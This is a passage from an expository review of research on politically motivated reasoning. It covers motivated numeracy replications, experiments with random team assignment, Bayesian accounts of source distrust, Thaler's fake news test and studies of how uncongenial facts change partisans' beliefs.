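Glüer-Pagin and Spectre ask where motivated reasoning is supposed to come into this explanation. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as adjusting the weight given to evidence according to whether it suits one's identity. They reconstruct the process that he thinks produces the numeracy result and conclude that it involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning".

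Maria's two cases show why someone might think so. When the quick answer upsets her, she works harder, calculates correctly and gives the numbers the weight they deserve. When it pleases her, she makes the same mistake that most people make about skin cream, where they have no identity to protect. What she wants to be true affects only whether she keeps calculating, and she never discounts numbers she has understood.

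How damaging this objection is depends on the definition of motivated reasoning. In Kunda's account, wanting a particular conclusion can affect which methods people use, so someone who checks only the bad news is a clear case. The objection weakens Kahan's argument more, because he used the numeracy result as evidence for his particular theory. A person who double-checks whatever surprises her would also get these results, even if she had no group to please.

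The objection also affects which remedy might help. If Maria understood the numbers and then discounted them, teaching her more arithmetic would not help. If she only stopped calculating too early, she might do much better if she always worked out both percentages, whether or not she liked her first impression.

### Whether number skills widen the gap

The handgun experiment is evidence for two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that people are more likely to find the right answer when it fits their views. The second, which made the study famous, is that this advantage is larger among people who are better with numbers. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote the journalist Ezra Klein's version of the second claim: "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them."

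The early results mostly favoured Kahan. Connor and colleagues count four studies that reproduced his finding, including Kahan and Peters's repeat of the original with 1,596 people and Nurse and Grant's study of 504 Australians, who interpreted numbers about climate change. But in 2017 Ballarini and Sloman reported that they had not found the effect. A guest post on Kahan's website, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their replication was convincing, and Kahan and Peters argued that Ballarini and Sloman had tested too few people.

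Connor and colleagues ran their own version with 746 people, most of them British. For the political problem, they replaced the handgun ban with a stricter immigration policy, which either increased or decreased radicalisation. Participants' political values affected whether they found the right answer, as Kahan would predict. They found no sign that this effect was larger among more numerate participants.

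This is only weak evidence against a role for skill. The researchers had planned to test 1,600 people but ran out of money. They estimated that with a sample of 746, they could reliably detect an effect of skill only if it was larger than the whole effect of political values they found. Their numeracy test was rather easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it may not have separated very skilled people from fairly skilled ones. Participants also had to spend ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the problem, which may have changed how they approached it.

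Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 Americans six problems each and varied how hard the numbers were. Four were political, covering gun control, Obamacare, welfare and climate change. For each participant, two of these had right answers that liberals would like and two had right answers that conservatives would like. In the easy version of the skin cream problem, 20 of the 30 people who used the cream got better, compared with 15 of the 30 who didn't use it.

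Participants did better when the right answer fit their views, and neither the difficulty of the problem nor their numeracy changed this. More numerate people got more answers right, including answers that conflicted with their views.

The results for the easy problems are hard to explain in Kahan's way. He thinks numerate people go wrong because a misleading first impression pleases them and they stop there. But in these problems, comparing only the two numbers in the top row gives the right answer, so people who gave the wrong answer that suited their views can't just have stopped at that comparison. Baker and colleagues suggest that people might be taking their earlier beliefs into account or dismissing the numbers as fake. They may also have misunderstood the question and said what they believed about gun laws instead of what the table showed.

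The same feature makes the study a less direct test of the claim about skill. In the original experiment, a numerate person who disliked the quick answer could do the calculation and find that it was wrong. Calculating in Baker's problems would usually have shown her that the unwelcome answer was correct, so her skill gave her less of an advantage in selectively rejecting answers she disliked.

Persson and colleagues followed the original study more closely in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Their study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and they chose their analysis in advance, but they didn't find that bias increased with numeracy. In a Swedish study about immigration and crime, Lind and colleagues found that numerate people were less biased than others.

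Volunteers from survey websites may differ from the public in ways that hide an effect of skill. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tried to address this and other criticisms of earlier replications by using a large probability sample, drawn at random from the American population. Their paper's title gives the result: *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023).

Misinformation researchers have found something similar without using tables of numbers. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits in people who judged whether claims about politics or Covid vaccines were true. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first intuition, were better at telling true claims from false ones. But none of the 15 traits was robustly linked to how much more readily people accepted claims that fit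 their views than claims that didn't.

The advantage for congenial answers is therefore fairly well established, but it probably doesn't generally grow much with numeracy. Kahan was still right that poor understanding doesn't explain the disagreement. If it did, the most numerate people should have been much less partisan than everyone else, and in most of these studies they weren't. Numeracy makes people more accurate on both congenial and uncongenial questions, and the gap in accuracy between the two stays roughly the same.

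### Where ability might amplify bias

The effect of ability may depend on the topic. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, a working paper from Vienna, gave a news quiz to 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK. Most of the 16 questions were about immigration, climate change, inequality or what they call "science", which also covers public health and subjects prone to conspiracy theories. One asked British participants whether more than 20% of people in the UK are Muslim. The correct answer is no, which is unwelcome to someone who thinks there are too many Muslim immigrants.

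Earlier researchers usually sorted people by party or general ideology. Cefala and colleagues instead asked participants for their opinions on each topic and counted them as biased on a topic only if those opinions leaned consistently one way. They measured ability with a short version of Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, and used education as a second measure. On every topic, the correct answers were split evenly between the two sides, so a person who always chose the answer that favoured their own side would get half the questions right.

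Participants answered 40.5% of questions correctly when the right answer was uncongenial, and 18 percentage points more when it was congenial. Scores on both kinds of question were about one point higher for each extra correct answer on the pattern test, and a little under two points higher for each step up a five-step scale of education. Ability therefore helped people accept uncongenial and congenial truths equally, and didn't clearly change the gap between them.

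The results were different on particular topics. Each step of education widened the gap by about 4 points on science and narrowed it by about 4.5 points on immigration. Higher scores on the pattern test narrowed the gap on inequality. Cefala and colleagues think education widens the gap on science because educated people have stronger opinions about it, and they found that people with more ability tended to be more strongly biased on that topic. If so, educated people may just have more beliefs to defend, and education needn't make anyone better at defending them.

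Both effects of education are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers tested several topics and two measures of ability. But they asked only four questions about science and four about immigration, and different questions might have changed the pattern. Education also isn't the same as numeracy, and the results aren't a replication of Kahan's experiment. They do show that ability can be associated with more bias on one topic and less on another, which might help explain why researchers who used different topics disagreed.

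The size of the gap also needs explaining, because an earlier study by Angelucci and Prat, which used an easier quiz, estimated a gap of only about 2 points. Cefala and colleagues argue that harder questions leave more room for motivated reasoning. But the average score on their quiz was 8.1 out of 16, barely better than guessing. Someone who has no idea what share of the population is Muslim will answer based on what they already believe about immigration, whether or not they want those beliefs to be true.

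Participants then retook the quiz with a report next to each question, knowing that the report would be right 75% of the time. Since their own answers were right only about half the time, they should usually have switched when the report disagreed with them, but they switched only 31% of the time. They were 3.6 percentage points less likely to give up a congenial answer for an uncongenial one than the reverse. People were generally reluctant to revise their answers, and only a small part of that reluctance depended on which side the new answer favoured. On science questions, this difference was larger among people who did well on the pattern test.

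### Randomly assigned teams

Participants in these studies came with their own politics. Democrats and Republicans read different news, know different facts and hold different values, so their answers may differ for reasons other than a wish to protect an identity. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* points out that party loyalty and political values are so closely linked in a two-party country that researchers can hardly tell which of them people are defending. Maria might resist a study that favours concealed carry because her group would disapprove, or because she thinks guns are wrong.

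*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) avoided these problems by assigning identities at random in two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that supposedly showed where they belonged, but the researchers actually put them at random on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements favouring one country or the other, such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece", were true.

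People accepted statements that favoured their own team more readily than statements that favoured the other team. The two teams didn't differ in their prior knowledge of Spain and Greece, so knowledge can't explain the gap in acceptance. In signal detection terms, people had a lower threshold for accepting claims that made their own team look good.

People seem to judge real political claims in much the same way. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023) examined how people judge statements by politicians. Whether a statement fitted their politics had an effect of about 0.66 on how readily they believed it, but only about 0.08 on how well they told true statements from false ones. They were slightly better at telling them apart when the statements fitted their politics. Partisans may therefore be nearly as good at recognising which of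 their opponents' claims are true as they are with their own side's, but require more evidence before they accept an opponent's claim.

The results from the random teams are the best evidence so far that an identity can bias people's judgment by itself, but they don't quite rule out unbiased reasoning. Someone who thinks she is clever and has just been told that she has a Spanish sort of personality might reasonably conclude that Spaniards are a little cleverer than she thought. She would then find the claim about Nobel Prizes more plausible even if she didn't care whether it was true. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to support their team.

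We also can't tell from these experiments how large the effect would be for someone like Maria. She has spent years with her group and may have built much of her social life around it, so she has far more to protect than somebody who joined Team Greece a few minutes ago. But she also knows a lot about guns, while most Americans probably know very little about Spanish and Greek Nobel laureates. People who know less are freer to give the answer they prefer, so the bias could be larger for the invented teams.

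The team experiments provide little support for Kahan's explanation. He thinks people protect their identities because they would lose friends and opportunities if they disagreed with their group, but nobody on Team Greece could lose anything by admitting that Spain had won more Nobel Prizes. If people favour a team even when they have nothing to lose, fear of rejection can't be the only reason. They may enjoy thinking well of any group they belong to. Researchers could test Kahan's explanation more directly by telling a random half of each team that their teammates would see their answers. If he is right, the bias should be larger in that half.

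## Telling motivated reasoning apart from differing prior beliefs

When someone dismisses a study that favours concealed carry, researchers can't easily tell whether they are protecting their place in their group or just find the result implausible given what they already believe. An experiment can't readily separate the two, because researchers can't randomly assign people long-held opinions about guns the way they can assign them to a team.

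Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard kinds of experiment often can't tell motivated reasoning apart from differing prior beliefs. In the first, which they call outcome switching, researchers describe the same methods to everyone but vary whether the result is congenial. Kahan's handgun problem works this way. In the second, a party cues experiment, everyone reads the same information, but researchers vary whether the source endorsing it is congenial. Switching a study's result changes both how much Maria wants it to be true and how plausible she finds it. Either could explain her reaction, so randomly assigning the result doesn't isolate the effect of political motivation.

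### Distrusting a surprising source

Someone with no stake in a question can still come to distrust a source because of what it reports. Suppose Maria is 90% sure that looser permit rules raise the homicide rate, her brother thinks there is only a 10% chance that they do, and neither minds which answer is right. A research institute they have never heard of reports that looser rules don't raise the rate. Both think there is a 50% chance that the institute is reliable, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise, it is equally likely to report either answer, whatever the truth is.

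To find out how likely each of the four possibilities is after the report, Maria and her brother multiply that possibility's earlier probability by the chance that the institute would have reported "not H" if it were true.

| Possibility | Chance of reporting "not H" | Maria | Her brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, institute reliable | 0 | 0.45 × 0 = 0 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 |
| H true, institute unreliable | 0.5 | 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
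| H false, institute reliable | 1 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 |
| H false, institute unreliable | 0.5 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Maria's probability for H is now 0.225/0.30, or 0.75, and her probability that the institute is reliable is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. Her brother's are 0.04 and 0.64. They started with the same opinion of the institute and reasoned in the same way, but she now thinks it is probably useless and he thinks it is probably good. If a researcher had asked them to rate the report, their answers would have looked much like those of the students who read about the death penalty. Yet the report had the same weight for both, since it cut each one's odds on H to a third of what they had been.

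The disagreement can spread to other subjects. Suppose the institute next reports that a new road surface prevents accidents, and neither Maria nor her brother had an opinion about it beforehand. Maria's confidence that the surface prevents accidents should rise from 50% to only 58%, while her brother's should rise to 82%.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) argue in *Reasoning about climate change* that when a report conflicts with most of what you know about a subject, it can be more reasonable to doubt the report than to decide that you have been wrong about nearly everything. Kahan would count some of this doubt as bias. In a passage they quote, he says that people reason badly whenever they let their existing beliefs determine the likelihood ratio, although he distinguishes this from protecting an identity.

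Maria didn't do that in the example. Her belief about guns affected her opinion of the institute, but she used the same likelihood ratio for H as her brother, 1/3. If she had first lowered her trust in the institute to 0.17 and then used that figure to decide how much the report should count, she would have made the mistake of using her prior belief twice, and her confidence in H would have fallen only to 87% instead of 75%. Engel and Glöckner describe this double counting in their account of the theft case, and people can do it without wanting any particular answer. To detect it, a researcher needs to know what Maria believed before and after the report and how much she trusted the institute beforehand, not just how she rated the report.

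Party cues have a similar innocent explanation. If you think your party usually supports good policies, its endorsement is evidence that a new policy is good. People also seem to consider a source's political leaning. In two studies described in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, participants were more persuaded by sources that made claims against their own political side. This is reasonable, since a gun-rights group, for example, has little reason to invent a finding that looser permit rules increase deaths. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested the idea that people use party cues as a shortcut. Getting people to think harder didn't weaken the influence of the cues. Giving them information about a policy did, which makes sense if people rely on cues mainly when they know little else.

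Researchers can try to address the objection by measuring people's prior beliefs. Party and belief are easier to separate than one might expect. Bago and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least somewhat, while 8% of moderate Democrats said it doesn't. Bago's team asked Americans how much they agreed with six arguments about climate change, three on each side. Some participants had unlimited time. Others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read, which left them little capacity for careful thought.

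Bago and colleagues found that having time to think made people's judgments of the case for man-made warming fit their prior beliefs about the climate more closely, but didn't increase the effect of party once the researchers controlled for those beliefs. This doesn't support the idea that people think carefully in order to defend their party. If they did, Republicans with time to think should have been harder on the case than hurried Republicans with the same prior beliefs. *Bayesian or biased?* similarly compared people's updated beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian and found that more analytic people came closer to the unbiased answer.

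These results don't rule out motivated reasoning, since a Republican may have first become sceptical about climate change because other Republicans were. Bago and colleagues accept that party can shape prior beliefs, but they argue that an effect of prior beliefs isn't positive evidence for a motive.

People can also expect a result they don't want, as when they think their candidate will lose. Tappin and other colleagues studied such cases in the 2016 American presidential election. According to PsyPost, people were most likely to change their beliefs when new information pointed to the result they wanted. Most Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win gave no extra weight to polls confirming this. This is evidence that desire affects belief, though wanting a candidate to win isn't the same as having an identity to protect.

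Believers and sceptics differ in more than their prior beliefs. *Belief in Hydroxychloroquine During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (2026) describes two experiments with people who did or didn't believe in hydroxychloroquine, a drug that some people promoted as a Covid treatment but that researchers later found didn't work. Participants read evidence about either hydroxychloroquine or "Drug A". Believers were more willing than sceptics to endorse hydroxychloroquine, but also Drug A and, in the second experiment, a treatment unrelated to Covid.

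Nobody had defended Drug A to their friends or built an identity around it. Perhaps the believers set a lower standard for medical evidence in general, or were more hopeful about treatments. If the experiment had included only hydroxychloroquine, the whole difference between the groups might have looked like motivated reasoning. Some of it may still have been motivated reasoning, but to estimate how much, a researcher would first have to subtract the difference that also appears for a drug with a neutral name. Few of the classic experiments allow this. We don't know, for example, whether supporters of the death penalty would have judged a badly designed study of a neutral subject less harshly than opponents would have.

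### A formula for the pull of identity

Economists have a way of stating the motivated account just as precisely. Suppose the evidence ought to leave Maria's brother 80% sure that looser permit rules raise homicide, but the belief that would suit him as a gun owner is 20%. Call the rational belief θR and the belief his identity favours θI. He settles on the belief θ that minimises

a(θ − θR)² + k(θ − θI)²

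where a is the weight he puts on accuracy and k is the weight he puts on identity. The first term is the cost of departing from the evidence, and the second is the cost of departing from his group. Because the differences are squared, small departures cost little and large ones cost a lot. To find the minimum, set the derivative 2a(θ − θR) + 2k(θ − θI) to zero, which gives

θ* = (aθR + kθI)/(a + k)

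With a = 1 and k = 0.25, his final belief is (0.8 + 0.05)/1.25, or 0.68. His identity has moved him 12 percentage points away from what the evidence supports, but he still believes that looser rules probably raise homicide, a conclusion few gun owners would welcome.

This is a simple case of the identity-utility models in economics, in which people benefit from holding beliefs that fit their identity and weigh that benefit against the harm of being wrong. In these models, the weighing need not be conscious.

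Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021), in *Motivated reasoning and democratic accountability*, use a similar formula for voters judging a politician in office. In their version, the weight on accuracy depends on how much uncertainty the evidence leaves. Clear evidence makes it harder to believe something else, so the motive affects belief most when the evidence is poor. If better evidence raised *a* from 1 to 2 in the example, the brother's belief would rise from 0.68 to 0.73.

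Little and colleagues distinguish two effects of the motive. It leads people with different loyalties to different beliefs, and it makes people respond less to what the politician does. In the example, whenever the rational belief changes by 10 points, the brother's belief changes by only 8. The researchers find that this weaker response generally harms voters' ability to hold politicians to account more than the partisan disagreement does.

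The two accounts are hard to separate because the formula can give the same answer under both. The brother would reach 68%, a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2, if he were protecting his identity, but an honest reasoner might also reach it by combining the new evidence with older evidence that pointed to 0.2. Nobody could tell from the 68% alone which kind of reasoner he was. Little and colleagues show that their model can be mapped onto standard models whose voters are perfectly Bayesian but have different preferences or information.

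His opinion of the source wouldn't show whether his reasoning is motivated either. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little examines how wanting to believe one thing distorts beliefs about others. If you want to think well of a politician and a newspaper reports that she has done badly, it's easier to keep your good opinion of her if you decide the newspaper is biased. But Maria came to distrust the institute in much the same way without wanting any particular conclusion to be true.

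Even some defenders of the motivated reasoning explanation concede that this problem is serious. Williams (2025), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, argues that the common replies to the critics fail and that progress requires a better theory of why attachment to a group would motivate biased beliefs. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, thinks researchers must vary the motive itself and that nobody has yet done so cleanly, though the experiments with randomly assigned teams come fairly close.

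### Messages that carry no information

The economist Michael Thaler found a way round the problem by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, put each participant through three steps:

1. The participant answers a factual question with a number. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, the year before Barack Obama took office, as 54 per million people and asked for the rate in 2016. The participant has to give a median guess, one that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low.
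2. She gets a message that the true answer is either greater or less than her guess. It comes from True News, which is always right, or from Fake News, which is always wrong, and she doesn't know which.
3. She says how likely it is that the message came from True News, on a scale from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10.

More accurate guesses and judgments improved her chance of winning a $10 bonus.

Suppose Maria guesses 50 per million and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. True News would tell her "greater than" if the figure is higher, and Fake News would tell her "greater than" if it is lower, so she should consider both sources equally likely to send that message. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should trust "greater than" exactly as much as "less than". This is true whatever she believes about crime, because her guess already reflects those beliefs.

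Thaler adds a term for motive to Bayes' rule:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × m

Here the odds are the odds that the message is true, m is how much more attractive it is to believe the message than to disbelieve it, and φ is how susceptible the person is to that attraction. For a perfect Bayesian, φ is zero. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the message itself adds nothing, so if people trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, the difference must come from the last term. Ordinary errors, such as clinging too tightly to prior beliefs or giving new evidence too little weight, can't explain the difference either, because someone who makes them will still judge both messages alike.

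Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 with 987 Americans who passed simple attention checks. About nine in ten preferred one party. The questions covered nine political topics, including crime, climate change, refugees and gun laws. On average, people thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't (roughly 62% against 53%). The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics. It ranged from about 4 points among people who rated the two parties equally to about 14 among the most partisan. Messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little.

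Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics. This follows from the design, in which someone whose guess is too high gets a Fake News message that the answer is higher still. People who guess too high on a political question often do so because they would like the answer to be high, so they welcome the false message. Participants did not trust Fake News more than True News on neutral questions.

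The gap might have arisen because people misunderstood what a median is or used their answers to show support for their party. But Thaler found about the same gap among people whose guesses lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds, for whom confusing the median with the average wouldn't matter. A Bayesian who wanted to show support could already have done so in her first guess, yet participants who had a chance to guess again were more likely to follow a message when it pointed in their own party's direction.

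A harder possibility to rule out is that people guessed hastily at first, then moved towards their real, more partisan beliefs when the second screen made them think again. People spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, which counts against this explanation but doesn't eliminate it. The main results also held up in a repeat of the experiment a year later.

The bias is real but modest. Going from 53% to 62% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, so changing the message from unwelcome to welcome had roughly the same effect as a weak piece of evidence. By comparison, the institute's report multiplied the odds against H by 3. A motive of the size Thaler measured could decide which way people lean when they have no other evidence, but it would probably not outweigh several good studies.

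### Learning what to want before or after the evidence

Outside a laboratory, nobody gets their news from a source that is always right or always wrong. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed a test to work with ordinary political information, based on the order in which people receive it. Under Bayes' rule, that order doesn't affect the final belief. If one fact doubles Maria's odds and another divides them by three, she ends up at two thirds of her original odds whichever she hears first.

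The order in which a motivated reasoner gets information could matter a good deal. If she learns that her party supports a proposal before she reads an argument against it, she has a reason to skim the argument or forget it. If she reads the argument first, she doesn't yet know it is unwelcome.

In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans read about six real proposals from state ballots, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. The researchers chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show some participants two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and others the reverse. Each participant also read a short argument for or against the proposal, either before or after seeing the politicians' names.

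In the second study, another 1,500 people read about three such proposals without any party names. They had to write an argument for or against each one, and could earn a bonus if it was persuasive. Some learned which side they would argue before they read four pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points each treatment added to support for a proposal, compared with an endorsement from the other party or with having to argue against it.

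| | Learned after the other information | Learned before it |
|---|---|---|
| Own party endorses the proposal | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Has to argue for the proposal | 7.1 | 11.8 |

The endorsements had a large effect, more than twice that of reading an argument for the proposal instead of one against it. But they had no more effect when they came first, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a very small difference in that direction. Participants also did not remember arguments that suited their party any better than other arguments. Little and Nunnari did find that participants rated arguments that agreed with their own prior opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, a familiar pattern that researchers have often taken for motivated reasoning.

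Arguing a side produced an order effect of nearly 5 points, which agrees with the earlier experiments on mock lawsuits. People who knew they would argue for a proposal became more favourable to it while reading, and this accounted for about half of the effect. They were at most slightly better at remembering information that helped their side, and that difference could easily be chance.

The null result for parties depends on Little and Nunnari's assumption that people who learn about an endorsement late don't fully reconsider the arguments they have already read. If people do reconsider them, a motive could distort their judgment equally in both orders, and the test wouldn't detect it. The proposals were also obscure, and few people would lose friends over ranked-choice voting. Little and Nunnari reply that they couldn't have run the test on abortion because everyone already knows where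 the parties stand.

Their test also can't detect a motive that shaped people's beliefs before the experiment and has no effect on how they take in anything new. Little and Nunnari think almost no experiment could, since such a person responds to every new fact exactly as an honest reasoner with the same starting belief would. (Other researchers compare people's responses to real and hypothetical versions of the same fact, which helps only if the motive affects how they respond.)

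Thaler's result seems to conflict with the null finding for parties, but he asked about issues the parties had disputed for years, and he removed the ordinary information that could have obscured a small bias. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend more time arguing. If they're right, arguing for her group every week may distort Maria's judgment more than belonging to it does.

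### Changing beliefs with uncongenial facts

If partisans were mostly protecting their identities, they shouldn't learn to trust an opponent who is repeatedly right. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) describes three experiments in which people repeatedly received messages from sources in both parties and then found out whether each message was accurate. At first they relied more on their own party's sources, especially if they felt strongly hostile towards the other party. With experience this bias shrank, and in some cases it reversed, as supporters of both parties came to rely on whichever sources were accurate. They learned in the same way whether the messages were political or neutral, but learned less well when a source's reliability was harder to judge.

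That last finding matters outside the laboratory, where people rarely get quick, undisputed feedback. Maria will probably never learn for certain whether an institute was right about permit rules, so she could reasonably keep distrusting it for years.

A defender of the motivated reasoning explanation could object that most experiments test people on subjects they barely care about. To address this, the political scientists Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu asked participants which issues mattered most to them and had a language model write arguments against their views on those issues. *The Fairest Test* reports that mildly worded counterarguments made people less certain and weakened their attitudes, even on issues they cared about deeply, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme. Experiments on Obama's health law in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*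 had similar results.

People sometimes harden their views, as the early theories of motivated reasoning predicted, but insults may cause this more than unwelcome facts do. Someone who gets an abusive message might also reasonably trust its author less. That explains why she would ignore the argument, but not why her views would become more extreme.

Doubts about whether American elections are honest provide the hardest test of whether facts can change beliefs tied to identity. For many people, doubting elections has become part of being a Republican, and earlier attempts to change their minds mostly failed. When researchers corrected false claims about Arizona's 2022 election for governor, for example, people gave up some of those claims but remained just as suspicious of elections in general.

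Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, suspected that the earlier corrections had been too brief. In the four days before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to one of two online courses. One had about 24 short modules on topics such as ballot handling and voting by non-citizens, and it corrected false claims by both parties. The other covered the three branches of government. Both had an AI tutor and rewarded people for learning the material, but not for changing their beliefs.

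The course on elections raised confidence in American elections by 9.6 points more than the other course did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and confidence in the 2020 election by 10.9 points more. Among people who began below the middle of the scale, the gains were about 15 points on both measures. People also became more confident about the coming election, which the course never discussed. Those who knew more about politics changed their minds more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge mainly helped people defend their side. The effects were still there two weeks later. Donald Trump had won by then, which probably made it easier for Republicans to think well of elections, but the comparison group had seen him win too.

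This experiment is strong evidence that people can take in facts that threaten a belief central to their group. Guess and Coppock had already found that people move towards the evidence on the death penalty and gun control, but belief in deterrence isn't a sign of party membership. It took 24 modules on election security to move the Republicans 10 or 15 points, though, and most people will never take such a course, so someone open to changing her mind may still hear too little from the other side to do it.

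The weaker claim, that people change their beliefs less than they should, hasn't been ruled out because nobody knows how much they should have changed them. Stagnaro and colleagues couldn't say what an unbiased reader of their modules would have believed by the end. Someone who weighted identity a quarter as much as accuracy, like Maria's brother in the formula, would change their beliefs by 80% of the amount the course warranted, and the result would still count as evidence that facts change people's minds.

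A motive needn't make people respond less to evidence. Little and colleagues also consider voters who want to think as highly as possible of their own side, rather than reach a particular belief. The motive adds the same amount to their opinion whichever way the evidence points, and they respond to each new fact exactly as much as neutral voters do. Two opposing partisans could read the same course and both move 10 points in the same direction, yet stay as far apart as before. The added amount shrinks only when the evidence leaves them less uncertain, so in this model a long run of good evidence would bring them together.

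## Answering hypothetically and arguing the other side

Nobody could say how far the Republicans who took the course on election security should have changed their minds. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, the economists Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tried to get around this problem by using people's hypothetical answers as the standard. They asked some participants what they would believe if a certain fact were true, told others that it was true, and compared the answers. A hypothetical question also lets people reason from an unwelcome fact without conceding it, so it might allow those invested in a view to set it aside briefly.

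### What people say a fact would do

Lilley and Wheaton surveyed 2,000 Americans about affirmative action, climate change, crime in cities run by each party, economic mobility, gun control, the Olympics, racial bias in policing, taxes on the richest 1%, and transgender athletes. Each participant answered questions on five of these nine issues, first guessing a figure for each. For crime, participants learned that New York and Los Angeles, the two largest cities with Democratic mayors, had 6.7 murders per 100,000 people. They then guessed the rate in the two largest cities with Republican mayors, Jacksonville and Fort Worth. The actual rate was 13.5, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*.

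For each issue, a random draw put participants in one of three groups.

| Group | What they learned after guessing | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | What they believed | (baseline) |
| Information | The true figure | What they believed | No detectable difference from the control group |
| Hypothetical | Three possible figures, one of them true, without finding out which | What they would believe if each figure were true | Clearly different from the control group |

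On crime, for example, participants said how far they agreed that Democratic mayors' policies create crime problems. People in the hypothetical group said that a figure of 13.5 would make them think better of those mayors. But people who learned that the figure really was 13.5 answered just like the control group. The same thing happened on average across all the issues, and the gap between hypothetical and real reactions was statistically significant on five of the nine taken singly. (Lilley and Wheaton chart the size of the gap but give no figures for it.)

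Distrust of the source can't easily explain this gap. Both the participants' guesses and the hypothetical questions were about what the FBI or NASA had reported, so someone who distrusts those organisations should have discounted their figures in both cases. The gap came mostly from people who found the fact unwelcome. On crime these were mostly Republicans, and on policing they were Democrats, most of whom had overestimated the share of people shot and killed by police who were Black (the actual figure was 26.4%).

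Lilley and Wheaton conclude that motivated reasoning is pervasive in politics. They treat people's forecasts as the amount by which they should have changed their minds, but the forecasts may be wrong. Four cities are weak evidence of how Democratic mayors affect crime, so someone who hardly reacts to the murder rates may be reasoning well. People answering the hypothetical question saw three different figures in turn and gave an opinion after each, which may have suggested that their opinion ought to vary.

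The result for uncongenial facts is also weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. Lilley and Wheaton count a fact as uncongenial to one party if it lies closer to the other party's typical guess, so uncongenial facts are also more surprising. People naturally expect a surprising fact to change their minds more. If the facts changed nobody's mind, and everyone had forecast a change in proportion to their surprise, the gap between forecast and actual change would be widest for uncongenial facts even if nobody's reasoning were motivated. The researchers adjusted for issue, demographics and ideology, but not for how far off each person's guess was.

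People also misjudge how they would react, and their errors don't always flatter them. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) showed some Americans a short profile of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator from Minnesota, and showed others the same profile plus an accusation of sexual harassment. Participants rated how likely they were to support him on a seven-point scale, then imagined how they would have answered in the other group.

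| | Real effect of the accusation | Effect implied by comparing real and imagined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | −2.01 | −1.07 |
| Democrats | 0.02 | −0.49 |

Republicans abandoned Cornish in larger numbers than they had predicted, even though the accusation was unwelcome to them. Democrats predicted that it would reduce their support for him, but it had little effect, which suggests that hardly any had supported him in the first place. (*Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* later corrected two numbers in the paper but changed none of its conclusions.) If imagined and real reactions can differ this much in either direction, a gap between them is, on its own, weak evidence of motivated reasoning.

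### Holding people to their answers

Answering hypothetically did affect how people later responded to the real fact. At the end of the survey, Lilley and Wheaton told the hypothetical group the true figures and asked for their actual beliefs. Each issue had two closely related questions, only one of which people had answered hypothetically. On climate change, one asked whether the climate was changing and the other whether the government should take strong action.

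People mostly did what they had said they would do on the question they had already answered, but on the other question the gap was almost as large as the one between people who answered hypothetically and people who simply learned the fact. Brian Wheaton describes the procedure as tying people's hands. Someone who has just said that 19 record-breaking years would convince her that the climate is changing can hardly keep her old view when she learns that there were 19, but she hasn't committed herself on what the government should do.

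A week later, the gap had partly reopened on the first question too. It was still smaller than the gap on the second, but the difference was statistically significant by only one of the researchers' two methods of scoring beliefs.

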